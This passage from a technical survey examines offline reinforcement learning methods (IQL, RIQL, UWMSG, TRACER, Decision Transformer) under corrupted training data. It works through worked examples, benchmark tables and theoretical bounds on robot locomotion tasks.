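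Suppose each critic misses the target by 2 plus a fifth of the current size of V. In the first round, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the miss is 4, so the estimates are 14 and 6, and V drops to 6. In the second round, the target is 6.4 and the miss is 3.2, so the estimates are 9.6 and 3.2, and V drops to 3.2. The next table continues this calculation and compares it with a constant miss of 2.

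| Round | V, constant miss | V, growing miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.1 | −0.1 |
| 10 | −3.0 | −7.9 |
| 20 | −7.6 | −36.6 |
| 50 | −9.9 | −802 |

With a constant miss, V levels off at −10. The final error of 20 is ten times the miss, which is the usual limit of 1/(1−γ). If the miss grows as V falls, the error can keep growing. Once V is negative, each round lowers the target and widens the gap between the critics, which lowers the next minimum further. In this example, V never stops falling if the miss grows by more than 1 − γ for every point that V loses, which is only 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

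Yang and colleagues plot the falling Q-values on Hopper on an axis that extends down to −4,000. They attribute the fall to taking the minimum across critics, which repeatedly lowers the estimates when the targets have heavy tails. With a single critic, high and low errors can partly cancel.

The comparison with a single critic isolates the effect of the minimum, because both versions learn from the same false records and use the same kind of backup. The evidence for feedback would be stronger if Yang and colleagues had also recorded the gap between the critics, since a gap that widened as the values fell would confirm it. A constant error of about 43 could also lower Hopper's values to −4,000, but they would then level off.

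If all values fall together, the policy need not suffer, since IQL's imitation weights depend only on Q − V. But when estimates are in the thousands, an error of 0.1% is several points. With β = 3, a spurious difference of 2 between the estimated values of two actions changes their relative weight by a factor of about 400. The policy may then imitate a few arbitrary records and ignore the rest, which could explain why IQL did worse on Hopper than plain imitation.

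### Normalized observations

Besides changing the loss and how it combines its critics, RIQL normalizes its input observations. It subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that coordinates with large values don't dominate the network. It computes both statistics over all states and next states together, because either could be corrupted.

The corruption hardly affects these statistics. Uniform noise of up to one standard deviation in either direction has a third of the coordinate's variance. If it affects 30 per cent of the next states and no current states, it raises the pooled variance by about 5 per cent and the standard deviation by about 2.5 per cent.

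Fujimoto and Gu found little benefit from normalization on clean data, but Yang and colleagues found that it improved IQL in most settings with corrupted data.

### The Huber loss

The Huber loss grows with the square of small residuals but only in proportion to large ones. If x is the Q target minus the estimate, the version printed in the paper is

x² / (2δ) if |x| ≤ δ

|x| − δ/2 if |x| > δ

The gradient shows how strongly a record affects the critic. With δ = 1, the Huber loss and half the squared residual compare as follows.

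| Residual x | Gradient of x²/2 | Gradient of the Huber loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −200 | −200 | −1 |

The outlier's gradient is 400 times as large as the ordinary record's under the squared loss, but only twice as large under the Huber loss.

Suppose the log contains ten records of the same state and action. Seven have the correct target of 100, and three have false next states that give a target of −300. Minimizing the squared loss gives the average, −20. Under the Huber loss, each correct record pulls the estimate up with a force of 100 − Q, and each false one pulls it down with a force of 1. The forces balance when 7 · (100 − Q) = 3, so Q ≈ 99.6.

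The Huber loss reduces the error in this example from 120 to about 0.4. If every step had the same error, the total at γ = 0.99 would be about 43 instead of 12,000.

The same property can be dangerous when an extreme target is genuine. If the action really does send the robot down a staircase three times in ten, the correct value is −20, but the Huber loss still gives 99.6. The benchmark can't show this problem because its simulated robots always respond the same way to the same action in the same state.

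The example also assumes that the critic cannot fit every record separately. A network flexible enough to do so can reach zero loss with either formula, so the Huber loss only slows the fitting of false records. That could still delay a collapse until after training ends.

### A quantile instead of the minimum

RIQL trains K critics instead of two. It sorts their estimates from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

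α · (K − 1) + 1

If the position falls between two estimates, RIQL interpolates. Suppose K = 5 and the estimates are 40, 52, 55, 58 and 70, which average 55.

| α | Position | Value used | Penalty below the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 44.8 | 10.2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 52 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 55 | 0 |

For example, at α = 0.1, RIQL takes the value 40 per cent of the way from the lowest estimate to the second lowest. Setting K = 2 and α = 0 gives clipped double Q-learning. RIQL uses this quantile both to fit V and to weight the imitation. Yang and colleagues found larger penalties for the corrupted records than for the clean ones, as they intended.

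A quantile can be more pessimistic than the minimum of two critics. If the estimates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the minimum of two lies about 0.56σ below the average. With five critics, the α = 0.25 quantile lies 0.50σ below the average, and the α = 0.1 quantile about 0.90σ below. The main advantage of α = 0.25 is that one critic with an extremely low estimate can't drag the result down on its own.

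For corrupted next states on Hopper, where the values had exploded, Yang and colleagues set K = 5 and α = 0.5 in both the random and the adversarial tests. Setting α to 0.5 takes the median, which on average applies no penalty. In this setting, RIQL removes the pessimism that caused the fall.

The extra critics cost little. Yang and colleagues report 9.2 seconds per 1,000 updates on Hopper for RIQL and 8.7 for IQL.

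### Which change helps against which fault

Yang and colleagues removed one component at a time and averaged the scores on Hopper and Walker2d. Normalization helped against all four kinds of corruption. The quantile helped more against false states and actions, and the Huber loss helped more against false rewards and next states. When they corrupted all four entries at once, each at 20 per cent, removing the Huber loss lowered the scores most.

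When Yang and colleagues removed the quantile and went back to clipped double Q-learning, they found that the quantile mattered less for corrupted next states than for corrupted states and actions. This is surprising because, if taking the minimum always caused an explosion with corrupted next states, the change should have been disastrous.

The explosion probably needs both extreme targets and the minimum, with large errors entering through the false records and the minimum feeding them back. Using a single critic removes the minimum, while the Huber loss leaves extreme targets with little influence even though clipped double Q-learning still takes a minimum. Either change appears to prevent the worst of the damage. Plots of the Q-values for each reduced version of RIQL would test this explanation, since scores alone can't show why an agent avoided a collapse.

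Results with larger noise also fit the idea that the Huber loss limits the influence of outliers. Its gradient is the same for a residual of 200 as for one of 400, so doubling the noise should matter little. Doubling the random noise in the next states lowered RIQL's score from 78.2 to 77.8 on Walker2d and from 51.5 to 45.8 on Hopper. Under adversarial corruption, doubling its size did not hurt the Walker2d score, but the Hopper score fell from 65.7 to 29.9. A larger limit on the corruption lets the adversary find states with even lower values, although the 65.7 had a standard deviation of 21 across seeds.

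RIQL remained most vulnerable to corrupted states, scoring only 27.3 on HalfCheetah and 28.4 on Walker2d with random state noise. The Huber loss does not address this problem, because the error is in the state rather than the target.

### What Lemma 5 proves

Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using the Huber loss. Their Lemma 5 holds V fixed and assumes that each recorded target equals the correct expected target plus noise ε. The noise may have heavy tails, even an infinite variance, but its mean must be zero and the average of |ε|^(1+ν) must be finite for some ν > 0. With N records, the largest error in the fitted Q then shrinks at least as fast as

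N^(−min{ν/(1+ν), 1/2})

up to a constant. For ν = 1 or more, a thousand times as much data reduces this bound by a factor of about 32. For ν = 0.5, it reduces the bound by a factor of 10.

Corrupted next states may not satisfy the zero-mean condition. In the doorway example, the noise in the position averages zero, but the error in the target is always −3.6. Adversarial corruption is designed to lower the value. As printed, the assumption also requires the noise to average zero for each combination of s, a and s′. If the rewards are accurate, the target is then a fixed number, so the noise would have to be zero. The proof needs a zero mean only for each state and action, but corruption can violate this weaker condition too.

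The lemma assumes errors that average to zero, so it does not apply to the example with ten records, where they average −120. The Huber loss still comes within half a point of the correct value there, because most of the records have the right target. The benefit seen in practice also comes from this majority rather than from the lemma's condition, since the benchmark mostly tests whether a learner can ignore a corrupted minority.

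The theory in *Exact Policy Recovery in Offline RL* is closer to that problem. It allows for rewards with infinite variance and for an attacker who arbitrarily alters a small fraction of the rewards and transitions. Its algorithm estimates averages with a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. In the example, dropping the three highest and three lowest targets leaves four correct ones, whose mean is exactly 100.

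Lemma 5 also covers only one round of fitting, because it keeps V fixed. In training, an error in Q changes V and therefore the next targets. Yang and colleagues' theorem on IQL's robustness takes the optimal value function as given, and they use the lemma to justify that assumption. If corrupted next states bias the targets, the assumption is in doubt as well.

### The meaning of δ

In the printed formula, a small δ makes the loss almost proportional to the absolute residual, and a large δ makes it behave like the squared loss. An appendix describes the reverse, with a small δ making the loss resemble the squared loss and RIQL resemble IQL, and a large δ bringing the loss closer to the absolute loss.

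The settings for the random benchmark fit the appendix better. Yang and colleagues used δ between 1 and 3 for corrupted rewards and next states, where the Huber loss helped most, and between 0.1 and 0.5 for corrupted states and actions, where it helped less. Under the printed formula, they would have used the least robust loss for the corruption that produces the most extreme targets. The discrepancy would be explained if their code switches between the two parts of the loss at 1/δ, or at another threshold that falls as δ rises.

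The instructions published with Yang and colleagues' code explain how to set the kind, rate and size of corruption but do not mention δ. In PyTorch's standard function, *torch.nn.functional.huber_loss*, δ works in the same direction as in the printed formula, though the function also multiplies the whole loss by δ. Anyone who copies the published settings into that function could therefore get the opposite of the intended effect. All of these versions agree at δ = 1, the value Yang and colleagues used for false next states on Hopper and Walker2d, so the confusion does not affect their explanation of those results.

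Tuning is a bigger practical problem. Yang and colleagues recommend a small α for mixed corruption and a larger one when only the next states are corrupted. Someone with a faulty log may not know which entries are wrong, and without a simulator they can't compare settings by their test scores. A fairer test would use the same settings for all kinds of corruption and compare RIQL with both standard and single-critic IQL.

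### When corruption continues online

An agent that keeps learning online receives new records, which could correct a damaged critic. But the fault that corrupted the old log may corrupt the new records too. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*. They trained IQL and RIQL on logs with 30 per cent random corruption, then let the agents act in the real simulator and corrupted each new trajectory with 50 per cent probability. The corruption affected only the records stored for training.

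Their offline runs, which used five seeds and two million updates, also reproduced RIQL's large advantage over IQL with false next states. On Hopper, IQL scored 0.8 and RIQL 44.6, compared with 1.3 and 51.5 in the original 2023 benchmark. On Walker2d, they scored 14.9 and 80.0, compared with 17.7 and 78.2.

He and colleagues found heavy tails in the policies as well as in the targets. On Hopper, corruption raised the policy's kurtosis well above its clean value of about 0.3. (This is probably excess kurtosis, which subtracts the normal distribution's value of 3, since ordinary kurtosis can't be below 1.) RIQL's policy had heavier tails than IQL's. Heavy tails matter little in offline tests, where the agent takes its most probable action. Online, the agent samples actions to explore, so heavy tails lead it to try poor actions more often than its designers intended.

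Their method builds on policy expansion (PEX), which freezes the offline policy and trains a second policy beside it. Each policy proposes an action, and the agent usually picks the one with the higher Q-value. Robust Policy Expansion (RPEX) adjusts this choice by a term proportional to

(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / π(a | s)

The term is negative for an action worse than average, and dividing by a small probability makes it more negative. An action with Q − V = −2 and a probability of 0.01 gets −200, while one with a probability of 0.5 gets −4. RPEX caps positive values at 100 but allows negative ones down to −10,000, so it mainly suppresses rare, bad actions.

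The next table shows the RIQL-based scores before and after online training. The first three rows are for false next states only.

| Setting | Before | RIQL continued | With PEX | With RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 42.0 | 45.3 | 44.7 | 44.4 |
| Walker2d | 80.0 | 87.4 | 89.5 | 92.2 |
| Hopper | 44.6 | 54.2 | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Average over all tasks and corruption types | 58.4 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

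RPEX raised the overall average by about 20 points compared with continuing RIQL, but the gain averaged less than 2 points with false next states. Better exploration therefore helped mostly against the other faults, and most of the protection against false next states still came from RIQL itself.

Standard IQL still performed poorly after online training on new data. With false next states, its Walker2d score fell from 14.9 to 4.5, and its Hopper score rose only from 0.8 to 6.0. He et al. also tried more updates for each new trajectory, which often speeds up learning on clean data. This helped against false actions but slightly lowered performance overall. The overall drop could come from errors accumulating over the extra backups on corrupted records, or from the critic fitting the false records more closely.

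## Weighting or repairing suspect transitions

RIQL's Huber loss applies the same rule to every record. Other methods try to identify suspect records, then give them less weight or restore the true entries. None can identify every false record, because some look exactly like true ones.

### What corruption must cost

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much damage from corrupted data even the best learner cannot avoid. In their setting, an adversary inspects the finished dataset and replaces a fraction ε of its transitions with arbitrary ones. Average rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of the state and action. The tabular setting is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair. Episodes last H steps, and average rewards lie between 0 and 1.

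In the worst case, the learned policy's return falls short of the best by on the order of H · d · ε. This holds for any learning algorithm, even one that chose how to collect the data, and even if the adversary changes only rewards.

The factor d arises because an adversary can concentrate on the state-action pair with the fewest records. Suppose the parcel robot's log has a million records covering 1,000 pairs, so at least one pair has no more than 1,000 records. By changing 100 records, or 0.01 per cent of the log, an adversary can falsify a tenth of the evidence about that pair. In general, the share of false records for the rarest pair can reach dε.

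On the benchmark, which randomly corrupts data at a rate of 30 per cent, RIQL scored only 17 per cent lower than on clean data. This test is much milder than the worst case because random faults spread over the whole log. At the same rate, an adversary could rewrite all the evidence about one state-action pair in a table with only four.

The factor H comes from repeating a mistake. In the proof, the agent can stay in one state and take the same action for the rest of the episode. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability dε/2 at each step. The action with the fewest records either never gives a reward, or gives a reward of 1 with probability dε but the adversary has erased every such reward from the log. With probability at least a quarter, the log fits both cases equally well. If the learner then picks the wrong action, it loses dε/2 on average at each step, for about H steps.

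This loss doesn't involve a backup. A learner that averaged complete returns would face the same two possibilities and lose just as much. The theorem therefore isn't evidence that backups accumulate errors, even though its bound grows with the horizon.

The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose does use backups, working backwards from the last step and fitting the Q targets at each step with a regression method that tolerates some false records. If the data cover every feature direction about as well as possible, the algorithm's shortfall on a very large dataset is at most of order H³dε. One factor of H comes from adding up Bellman errors along the episode, and another from the size of the values, which can reach H. The third comes from splitting the data into H parts, which mainly simplifies the proof.

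At H = 100, this guarantee is 10,000 times weaker than the lower bound. Zhang and colleagues leave closing the gap to future work. Until someone closes it, the theory leaves open whether corruption necessarily causes extra error in learners that use backups.

### Rare or false

Zhang and colleagues also show that the learner sometimes needs to know ε. Their example is a single choice between two actions.

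Suppose the robot's log covers 1,000 trips. The log shows 950 trips through the main door, half of them successful, and 50 through a side door, all successful. It would look the same whether the side door always works, or it never works and someone has falsified all 50 records.

A learner that approaches the best policy when its data are clean has to choose the side door. If the records are false, it loses half a success per trip on average. A larger log doesn't help if the side door still accounts for 5 per cent of the records and an adversary can still change that many.

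A learner that knows up to 5 per cent of the records may be false can choose the main door instead, giving up half a success per trip if the side door was genuine. Knowing ε helps the learner decide how cautious to be, even though it doesn't identify the false records.

Knowing ε is unnecessary if the data cover every feature direction well, because the true records then outnumber the false ones everywhere. A robot learning online could also check by trying the side door.

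### When caution accumulates

Bounds that grow with the number of features, d, are useless when there are more features than records. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) assumes that only s of the d features, not identified in advance, affect rewards and transitions. The adversary corrupts whole trajectories, a fraction ε of the total.

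If the data cover the best policy but not necessarily others, corruption provably reduces the learned policy's return by at most about H³ · √(sκε), where s is the number of features that matter and κ measures how poorly the data cover the best policy in the worst feature direction. An earlier bound by Zhang and colleagues under the same kind of coverage has d, the total number of features, in place of s. With 10,000 features of which 20 matter, √d is 100 and √s is about 4.5.

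The regression method behind this bound is too slow for general use. A faster method changes the √ε in the bound to the fourth root of ε, which at 1 per cent corruption raises the factor from 0.1 to 0.32. Even with the faster method, Tran and colleagues know of no efficient way to carry out the critic's step.

Their analysis also shows that penalties meant to protect against errors can accumulate. Pessimistic value iteration subtracts a penalty from the critic's estimate for each state and action, and the next backup includes that penalty in its target. The learned policy's shortfall against the comparison policy is guaranteed to be at most twice the sum of the penalties along the comparison policy's path. If the learner doesn't know which features matter, each penalty has to allow for the worst possible set of features, and the sum becomes too large for the guarantee to be useful.

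Tran and colleagues avoid this by fixing the policy before they estimate its value. The critic's estimate then has to be cautious only at the starting state, not at every state and action. IQL's falling Q-values on Hopper were a practical example of caution accumulating through backups.

### The guarantee for IQL

Yang and colleagues prove a robustness result for IQL itself. Their Theorem 3 compares the policy IQL would learn from clean data with the one it learns from corrupted data. The second policy's value falls short of the first's by at most

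√(2M) · R/(1−γ)² · (√ε₁ + √ε₂) + 2R/(1−γ)² · √(Mζ/N)

Here R is the largest possible reward, N is the number of records, and M measures how well the data cover the policies that IQL imitates. The imitation errors on clean and corrupted data are ε₁ and ε₂. The total corruption, ζ, is a sum over records. Each record contributes twice the largest change that corruption could make to its Q target, plus the logarithm of the largest factor by which corruption changed an action's probability.

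The theorem assumes that IQL has already found the optimal value function V*. Under this assumption, a false reward or next state can distort the weights that IQL uses for imitation, but it cannot distort V and, through V, the targets of earlier states. The theorem therefore does not cover errors that build up through backups. Its factor of 1/(1−γ)² comes from choosing worse actions at every step and from the largest possible Q-value, much as the H in the lower bound comes from repeated mistakes.

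The corruption term shrinks to zero only if ζ grows more slowly than N. When 30 per cent of the records are false, ζ grows in proportion to N, so a larger dataset doesn't reduce the term.

For example, with γ = 0.99, R = 1 and the best possible coverage, M = 1, the term equals 20,000 · √(ζ/N). Two policies can differ in value by at most 200, so the bound is informative only if ζ/N is below 0.0001.

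False next states far exceed that limit. ζ is defined over every value function with values between 0 and 100, including ones that change abruptly between neighbouring points. In a deterministic simulator, moving the recorded next state by a millimetre therefore counts as a change of 100 in the target. With 30 per cent of next states false, ζ/N is 60 and the bound is about 155,000. The theorem is then compatible with any result, including IQL's collapse on Hopper.

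### Weights based on uncertainty

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) give suspect records less weight when fitting the critic. Their theory covers false rewards and next states but assumes the recorded states and actions are correct.

The weight depends on how firmly the rest of the dataset determines the critic's estimate at a record. Consider any two functions f and f′ that the critic could represent. The uncertainty at record i is the largest possible value of

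|f(s_i, a_i) − f′(s_i, a_i)| / √(λ + Σ_j (f(s_j, a_j) − f′(s_j, a_j))² / σ_j²)

where λ is a positive constant. The uncertainty is high if two functions can nearly agree on the whole dataset and still differ widely at this record. The algorithm then sets

σ_i² = max(1, uncertainty_i / α)

and fits the critic by minimizing the sum of (Q target − Q(s_i, a_i))² / σ_i². A smaller α reduces the weight of more records. Since each uncertainty depends on all the other weights, the algorithm starts with every σ at 1 and recalculates until no σ² changes by more than a factor of two.

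Suppose a critic with a single weight w predicts w for each of 100 ordinary records, whose targets are all 1, and 10w for one unusual record. The unusual record's true target is 10, so w = 1 would fit everything, but corruption has changed that target to −90. Ordinary least squares gives w = −4. With α = 0.1, and ignoring λ, the unusual record's σ² settles at about 9.5 while the others stay at 1. This gives w ≈ 0.05, which reduces the error on the ordinary records from 5 to 0.95.

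The improvement comes entirely from the shared weight. In a table, every state-action pair has its own estimate, and all records of a pair get the same σ, so the weighted average for the pair equals the ordinary one. Weighting stops a false record from distorting estimates elsewhere, but where it can't correct the estimate for that record's own state-action pair, the algorithm relies on pessimism, subtracting a penalty that is larger where the data are sparse.

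Ye and colleagues prove that corruption adds a term of order dζ/n to the shortfall in the linear case, where n is the number of episodes and ζ is the total change in the Q targets. They also prove a matching lower bound. They report that the earlier guarantee grew with √(ζ/n). If ζ is 100 over 10,000 episodes, ζ/n is 0.01 and its square root is 0.1.

Unlike Theorem 3, this guarantee covers errors made in the backups, because the proof tracks the regression at every step of the episode. But it assumes that the critic can represent the result of backing up any values within the permitted range, which rules out the kind of runaway feedback in the earlier two-state example. It also requires a known ζ, and its corruption term still doesn't vanish if a fixed share of the records is false.

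### From the theory to UWMSG

For neural networks, Ye and colleagues add weights to MSG, the method that trains a group of critics and acts on a low estimate. They call the result uncertainty-weighted MSG (UWMSG). It trains ten Q-networks and replaces the theoretical uncertainty with the standard deviation of their estimates:

σ² = max(standard deviation, 1)

If the networks' estimates for a record have a standard deviation of 20, the record gets a twentieth of the usual weight. With a residual of −200, its pull on the critic falls from 200 to 10. Under the Huber loss with δ = 1, the pull would be 1.

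In the paper that introduced UWMSG, the method beat MSG in all 12 combinations of task and corruption, using ten seeds. Its average return was 2,212.8, compared with 1,083.6 for MSG, an increase of 104 per cent. About two thirds of the total gain came from HalfCheetah, where raw returns can be much larger than on the other tasks.

*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* reports UWMSG's scores on the 2023 benchmark. The next table shows the normalized scores, averaged over the three tasks with random corruption.

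| False entry | MSG | UWMSG | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 2.1 | 7.3 | 39.4 |
| Action | 38.3 | 47.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward | 20.3 | 52.8 | 70.5 |
| Next state | 7.2 | 3.1 | 57.6 |
| Average | 17.0 | 27.5 | 60.0 |

Weighting more than doubled MSG's score on data with false rewards but did not help on data with false next states. One likely reason is that the weight depends on the state and action, not on the recorded next state. If the dataset covers an action well, a record of that action can keep nearly full weight even when its next state is wildly wrong. A record with a false reward can also keep nearly full weight, but the error it adds to the target is limited.

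Ye and colleagues' own results don't show this weakness. On Hopper, UWMSG's average return was 2,116 with random false next states and 2,021 with random false rewards. On the benchmark, the corresponding Hopper scores were 6.1 and 60.8. UWMSG's protection against false next states must therefore depend heavily on the dataset, the strength of the corruption or the training settings.

### TRACER and the spread of possible returns

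The paper that reports these scores proposes its own method, TRACER. TRACER keeps RIQL's Huber loss, its quantile over several critics and its weighted imitation. But each critic learns a distribution of possible returns instead of their average, and takes the recorded reward as an input along with the state and action.

TRACER treats this distribution as an unknown that the recorded entries can help to infer, which is the Bayesian part of the method. Extra networks predict each entry from the others and from the return:

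- the action from the state, reward, next state and return
- the reward from the state, action and return
- the state from the action, reward and return

One loss trains these networks to match the recorded entries. Another trains the critic to give nearly the same distribution when a predicted entry replaces the recorded one. Suppose the robot's log lists "turn left" but the next state shows that it drove forward. The network should predict "forward", and the second loss makes the critic's distributions for the two commands more similar. This reduces the false command's effect on the critic, though the command stays in the log.

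TRACER doesn't predict next states in this way, because that would require more inputs to the critic. Next states affect the critic through the Q target, as in IQL.

TRACER also reduces the weight of records whose return distribution has high entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. The weight is

1 / exp(entropy)

For a normal distribution, exp(entropy) is proportional to the standard deviation, so doubling the standard deviation halves the weight. In the paper's equations, this weight applies to the losses for predicted entries, not to the separate loss for the backup. The Huber loss is therefore still the main protection against an extreme Q target.

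To test whether entropy identifies corrupted data, the researchers drew batches of 32 clean and 32 corrupted records during training. The share of batches in which the corrupted records had the higher average entropy rose unevenly over time. Corrupted records also tended to have higher entropy when TRACER didn't use it for weighting.

Averaging over 32 records makes this test much easier than identifying a single corrupted record. If the two groups' entropies were normally distributed with means half a standard deviation apart, the corrupted half would have the higher average in about 98 per cent of batches. A single corrupted record would have higher entropy than a single clean one only about 64 per cent of the time, so weighting individual records by entropy would also reduce the weight of many clean ones.

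The next table compares TRACER with RIQL, again averaged over the three tasks.

| False entry | RIQL, random | TRACER, random | RIQL, adversarial | TRACER, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 39.4 | 43.2 | 52.2 | 57.1 |
| Action | 72.7 | 74.1 | 53.8 | 56.6 |
| Reward | 70.5 | 70.4 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 57.6 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 53.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 61.1 | 56.2 | 58.1 |

TRACER's small advantage over RIQL comes from corrupted states and actions, which RIQL's Huber loss does little to correct. The two methods score about the same with corrupted rewards and next states, where the error enters through the target. The RIQL scores are the ones Yang and colleagues published, and both papers used four seeds, so differences of one or two points mean little.

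The difference is larger when all four entries are corrupted at once, each at a rate of 30 per cent. TRACER averaged 24.5 over random and adversarial corruption, RIQL 20.3, IQL 18.3 and BC 16.0. UWMSG scored 7.1, slightly below MSG's 7.5.

If the four draws are independent, about 76 per cent of the records in this setting have at least one false entry. When an entry is false, the other three are all true only about 34 per cent of the time, so predicting it from them becomes unreliable. This may be one reason why even TRACER scores far lower here than with a single kind of corruption.

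### What happens to rare but true records

UWMSG and TRACER are both designed to reduce the errors that enter the critic. Neither shortens the chain of backups, so any remaining errors still accumulate.

Reducing errors in this way is risky if the suspect records are true. In the earlier example, seven of the ten records have a target of 100 and three have a target of −300. The correct value is 100 if the three are false, and −20 if the robot really falls down the stairs three times in ten.

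| Treatment of the three records | Estimate | Error if they are false | Error if they are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | −20 | 120 | 0 |
| A tenth of the weight | 83.6 | 16.4 | 103.6 |
| Huber loss | 99.6 | 0.4 | 119.6 |
| Replacement with the usual next state | 100 | 0 | 120 |

In this example, a treatment loses as much if the records are true as it gains if they are false. The robot's choice between the two doors posed the same problem.

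Neither UWMSG's nor TRACER's weights could distinguish the three records from the other seven. All ten have the same state and action, so UWMSG gives them equal weight and leaves the estimate at −20. If their rewards are also the same, TRACER's critic receives the same inputs and calculates the same entropy for all ten. Real logs rarely repeat a state exactly, so a network may partly separate such records. Still, both methods are better at flagging unfamiliar situations than at finding false records in familiar ones.

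A rare but true record may therefore lose weight even if only its location is unusual. Suppose the robot crossed a ramp only three times and found a shortcut to the dock. The value estimates from UWMSG's critics would probably differ at the ramp, which would reduce the weight of those records and lower the estimate the policy uses. The robot might then never take the shortcut. If the three crossings had ended in falls, down-weighting them would do less harm, because pessimism would keep the robot away from the ramp anyway.

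### Restoring an entry from its neighbours

Repairing the dataset before training would remove errors before backups could spread them. The easiest case needs no learned model. The benchmark's dynamics corruption changes next states but leaves states intact, so in an unbroken log, replacing each next state with the state from the following record would undo the corruption everywhere except at the ends of episodes.

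Yang and colleagues treat records as separate items, so their setting excludes this repair. Someone who still has a log's original order should therefore use it to make the repair before turning to a robust algorithm.

The order of the records can also distinguish a rare event from a false entry. If the robot really fell down the stairs, the following record starts at the bottom, but if only the next-state entry was false, it starts on the landing. A single four-part record doesn't contain this evidence, and the example with the two doors has no following record to check. An adversary could also defeat the check by changing the next-state entry and the start of the following record to match.

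Repair is harder if faults affect states and next states independently. If each is corrupted at a rate of 30 per cent, both copies of a position are correct in 49 per cent of cases, exactly one is wrong in 42 per cent, and both are wrong in 9 per cent. When the copies disagree, a model of the robot's motion could estimate which is more plausible. One option is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data and can fill in missing parts of a trajectory.

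A model used to repair transitions would have to learn from the same corrupted log. If a misaligned clock had shifted every position by one step, the model would treat the shift as normal and leave it uncorrected. It could also replace a rare but correct record with a more typical one. This can do more harm than giving the original record a low weight, because the altered record enters training at full weight and isn't marked as suspect. Keeping the original record and giving the repaired one a lower weight would limit the damage.

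Researchers who added the corruption themselves can check a repair method before training any agent by measuring how far the repaired entries are from the originals, separately for corrupted entries and for rare but correct ones. A method that restores most corrupted entries but also changes many of the rare correct ones would score well on the current benchmark and could still be dangerous on a real robot.

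## Learning without a Bellman backup: Decision Transformer and its robust variant

All the methods so far keep the Bellman backup and try to protect it from false records. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) drops the backup and treats offline reinforcement learning as sequence prediction, like language modeling. Its model, DT, predicts the next action from the past and the reward still to come. DT is a better control than BC for the claim that backups accumulate errors, because it learns from the recorded rewards, which BC ignores.

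### Asking for a return

DT labels every step of a logged run with its return-to-go, the plain sum of the recorded rewards from that step to the end:

R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

The run then becomes the sequence R_1, s_1, a_1, R_2, s_2, a_2 and so on. A transformer, a network that can relate each entry in a sequence to earlier ones, takes the last K steps and predicts each action from the entries before it. For continuous actions such as motor commands, training minimizes the mean squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions.

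The return-to-go is unknown at test time, so the user sets a target. Suppose the best logged run from the parcel robot's position took four steps to reach the dock, for an undiscounted return of 7. The user sets the target to 7, and DT outputs the kind of action taken in runs with that label. After a step with a reward of −1, the target becomes 8, and the process repeats until the episode ends.

Chen and colleagues reported an average score of 74.7 for DT and 63.9 for CQL on nine locomotion datasets. Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2022) retuned CQL for *CORL*, a library of offline algorithms with benchmark results, and got 73.8 for DT, 78.3 for CQL and 81.6 for IQL. Giving up the Bellman backup therefore brings no clear advantage on clean data from these tasks.

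Chen and colleagues also tested percentile BC, which imitates only the part of the dataset with the highest returns. On most tasks, DT did about as well as the best version of this simple method. DT may therefore need the labels for little more than telling good runs from bad ones.

### How a false reward spreads

The falsely recorded delivery from the earlier example adds 11 to the labels of that step and every earlier step in the run, while later steps and other runs keep their correct labels. With a Bellman backup, discounting shrinks the same error with each step back, but the error can reach every run that passes through the affected states.

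Several false rewards add up. If e_k is the error in the reward at step k, the label at step t is wrong by

e_t + e_{t+1} + … + e_T

This is the earlier identity for value errors, with γ = 1 and reward errors in place of residuals. Errors therefore accumulate along the trajectory even in DT, with no discount to limit them. The benchmark's random rewards add noise with a standard deviation of about 9.5 per step. At the start of a 1,000-step HalfCheetah run, the noise in the label has a standard deviation of about 9.5 × √1,000 ≈ 300, compared with 67 for the discounted value.

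However, prediction errors can't feed into later targets, because the labels come only from the log and don't change during training. An error therefore can't grow at every update as it did in the two-state example. DT's scores could still decline late in training, because the network can memorize false records.

An error of 300 is only about 2.4 points of normalized score in HalfCheetah. The runs in the medium-replay log differ by much more, because the agent that produced them was still learning. Random replacement also lowers the average label by 30 per cent, but it does so in every run and mostly preserves the order of the runs. It creates a mismatch at test time, since a target on the true scale may exceed every label in the log.

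### Decision Transformer on the corruption benchmark

Yang and colleagues ran DT as an additional baseline on the 2023 benchmark. The next table averages the scores over the three robots.

| False entry | DT, random | IQL, random | RIQL, random | DT, adversarial | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 51.1 | 33.5 | 39.4 | 50.2 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 20.7 | 63.3 | 72.7 | 13.4 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
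| Reward | 60.9 | 59.1 | 70.5 | 56.8 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 51.1 | 18.6 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 9.3 | 54.0 |
| Average | 46.0 | 43.6 | 60.0 | 42.7 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

DT's lead over IQL in the averages comes from the next-state row. DT stores whole trajectories without separate next-state entries, so Yang and colleagues list the same scores for corrupted states and corrupted next states. Without that row, IQL averages 52.0 to DT's 44.2 under random corruption and 41.0 to DT's 40.1 under adversarial corruption.

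The row may still understate DT's strength. The benchmark's dynamics corruption leaves the recorded states intact, so DT would train on clean data if it received those records in their original order. In Tarasov and colleagues' results, DT averages 60.2 on the clean versions of these three datasets.

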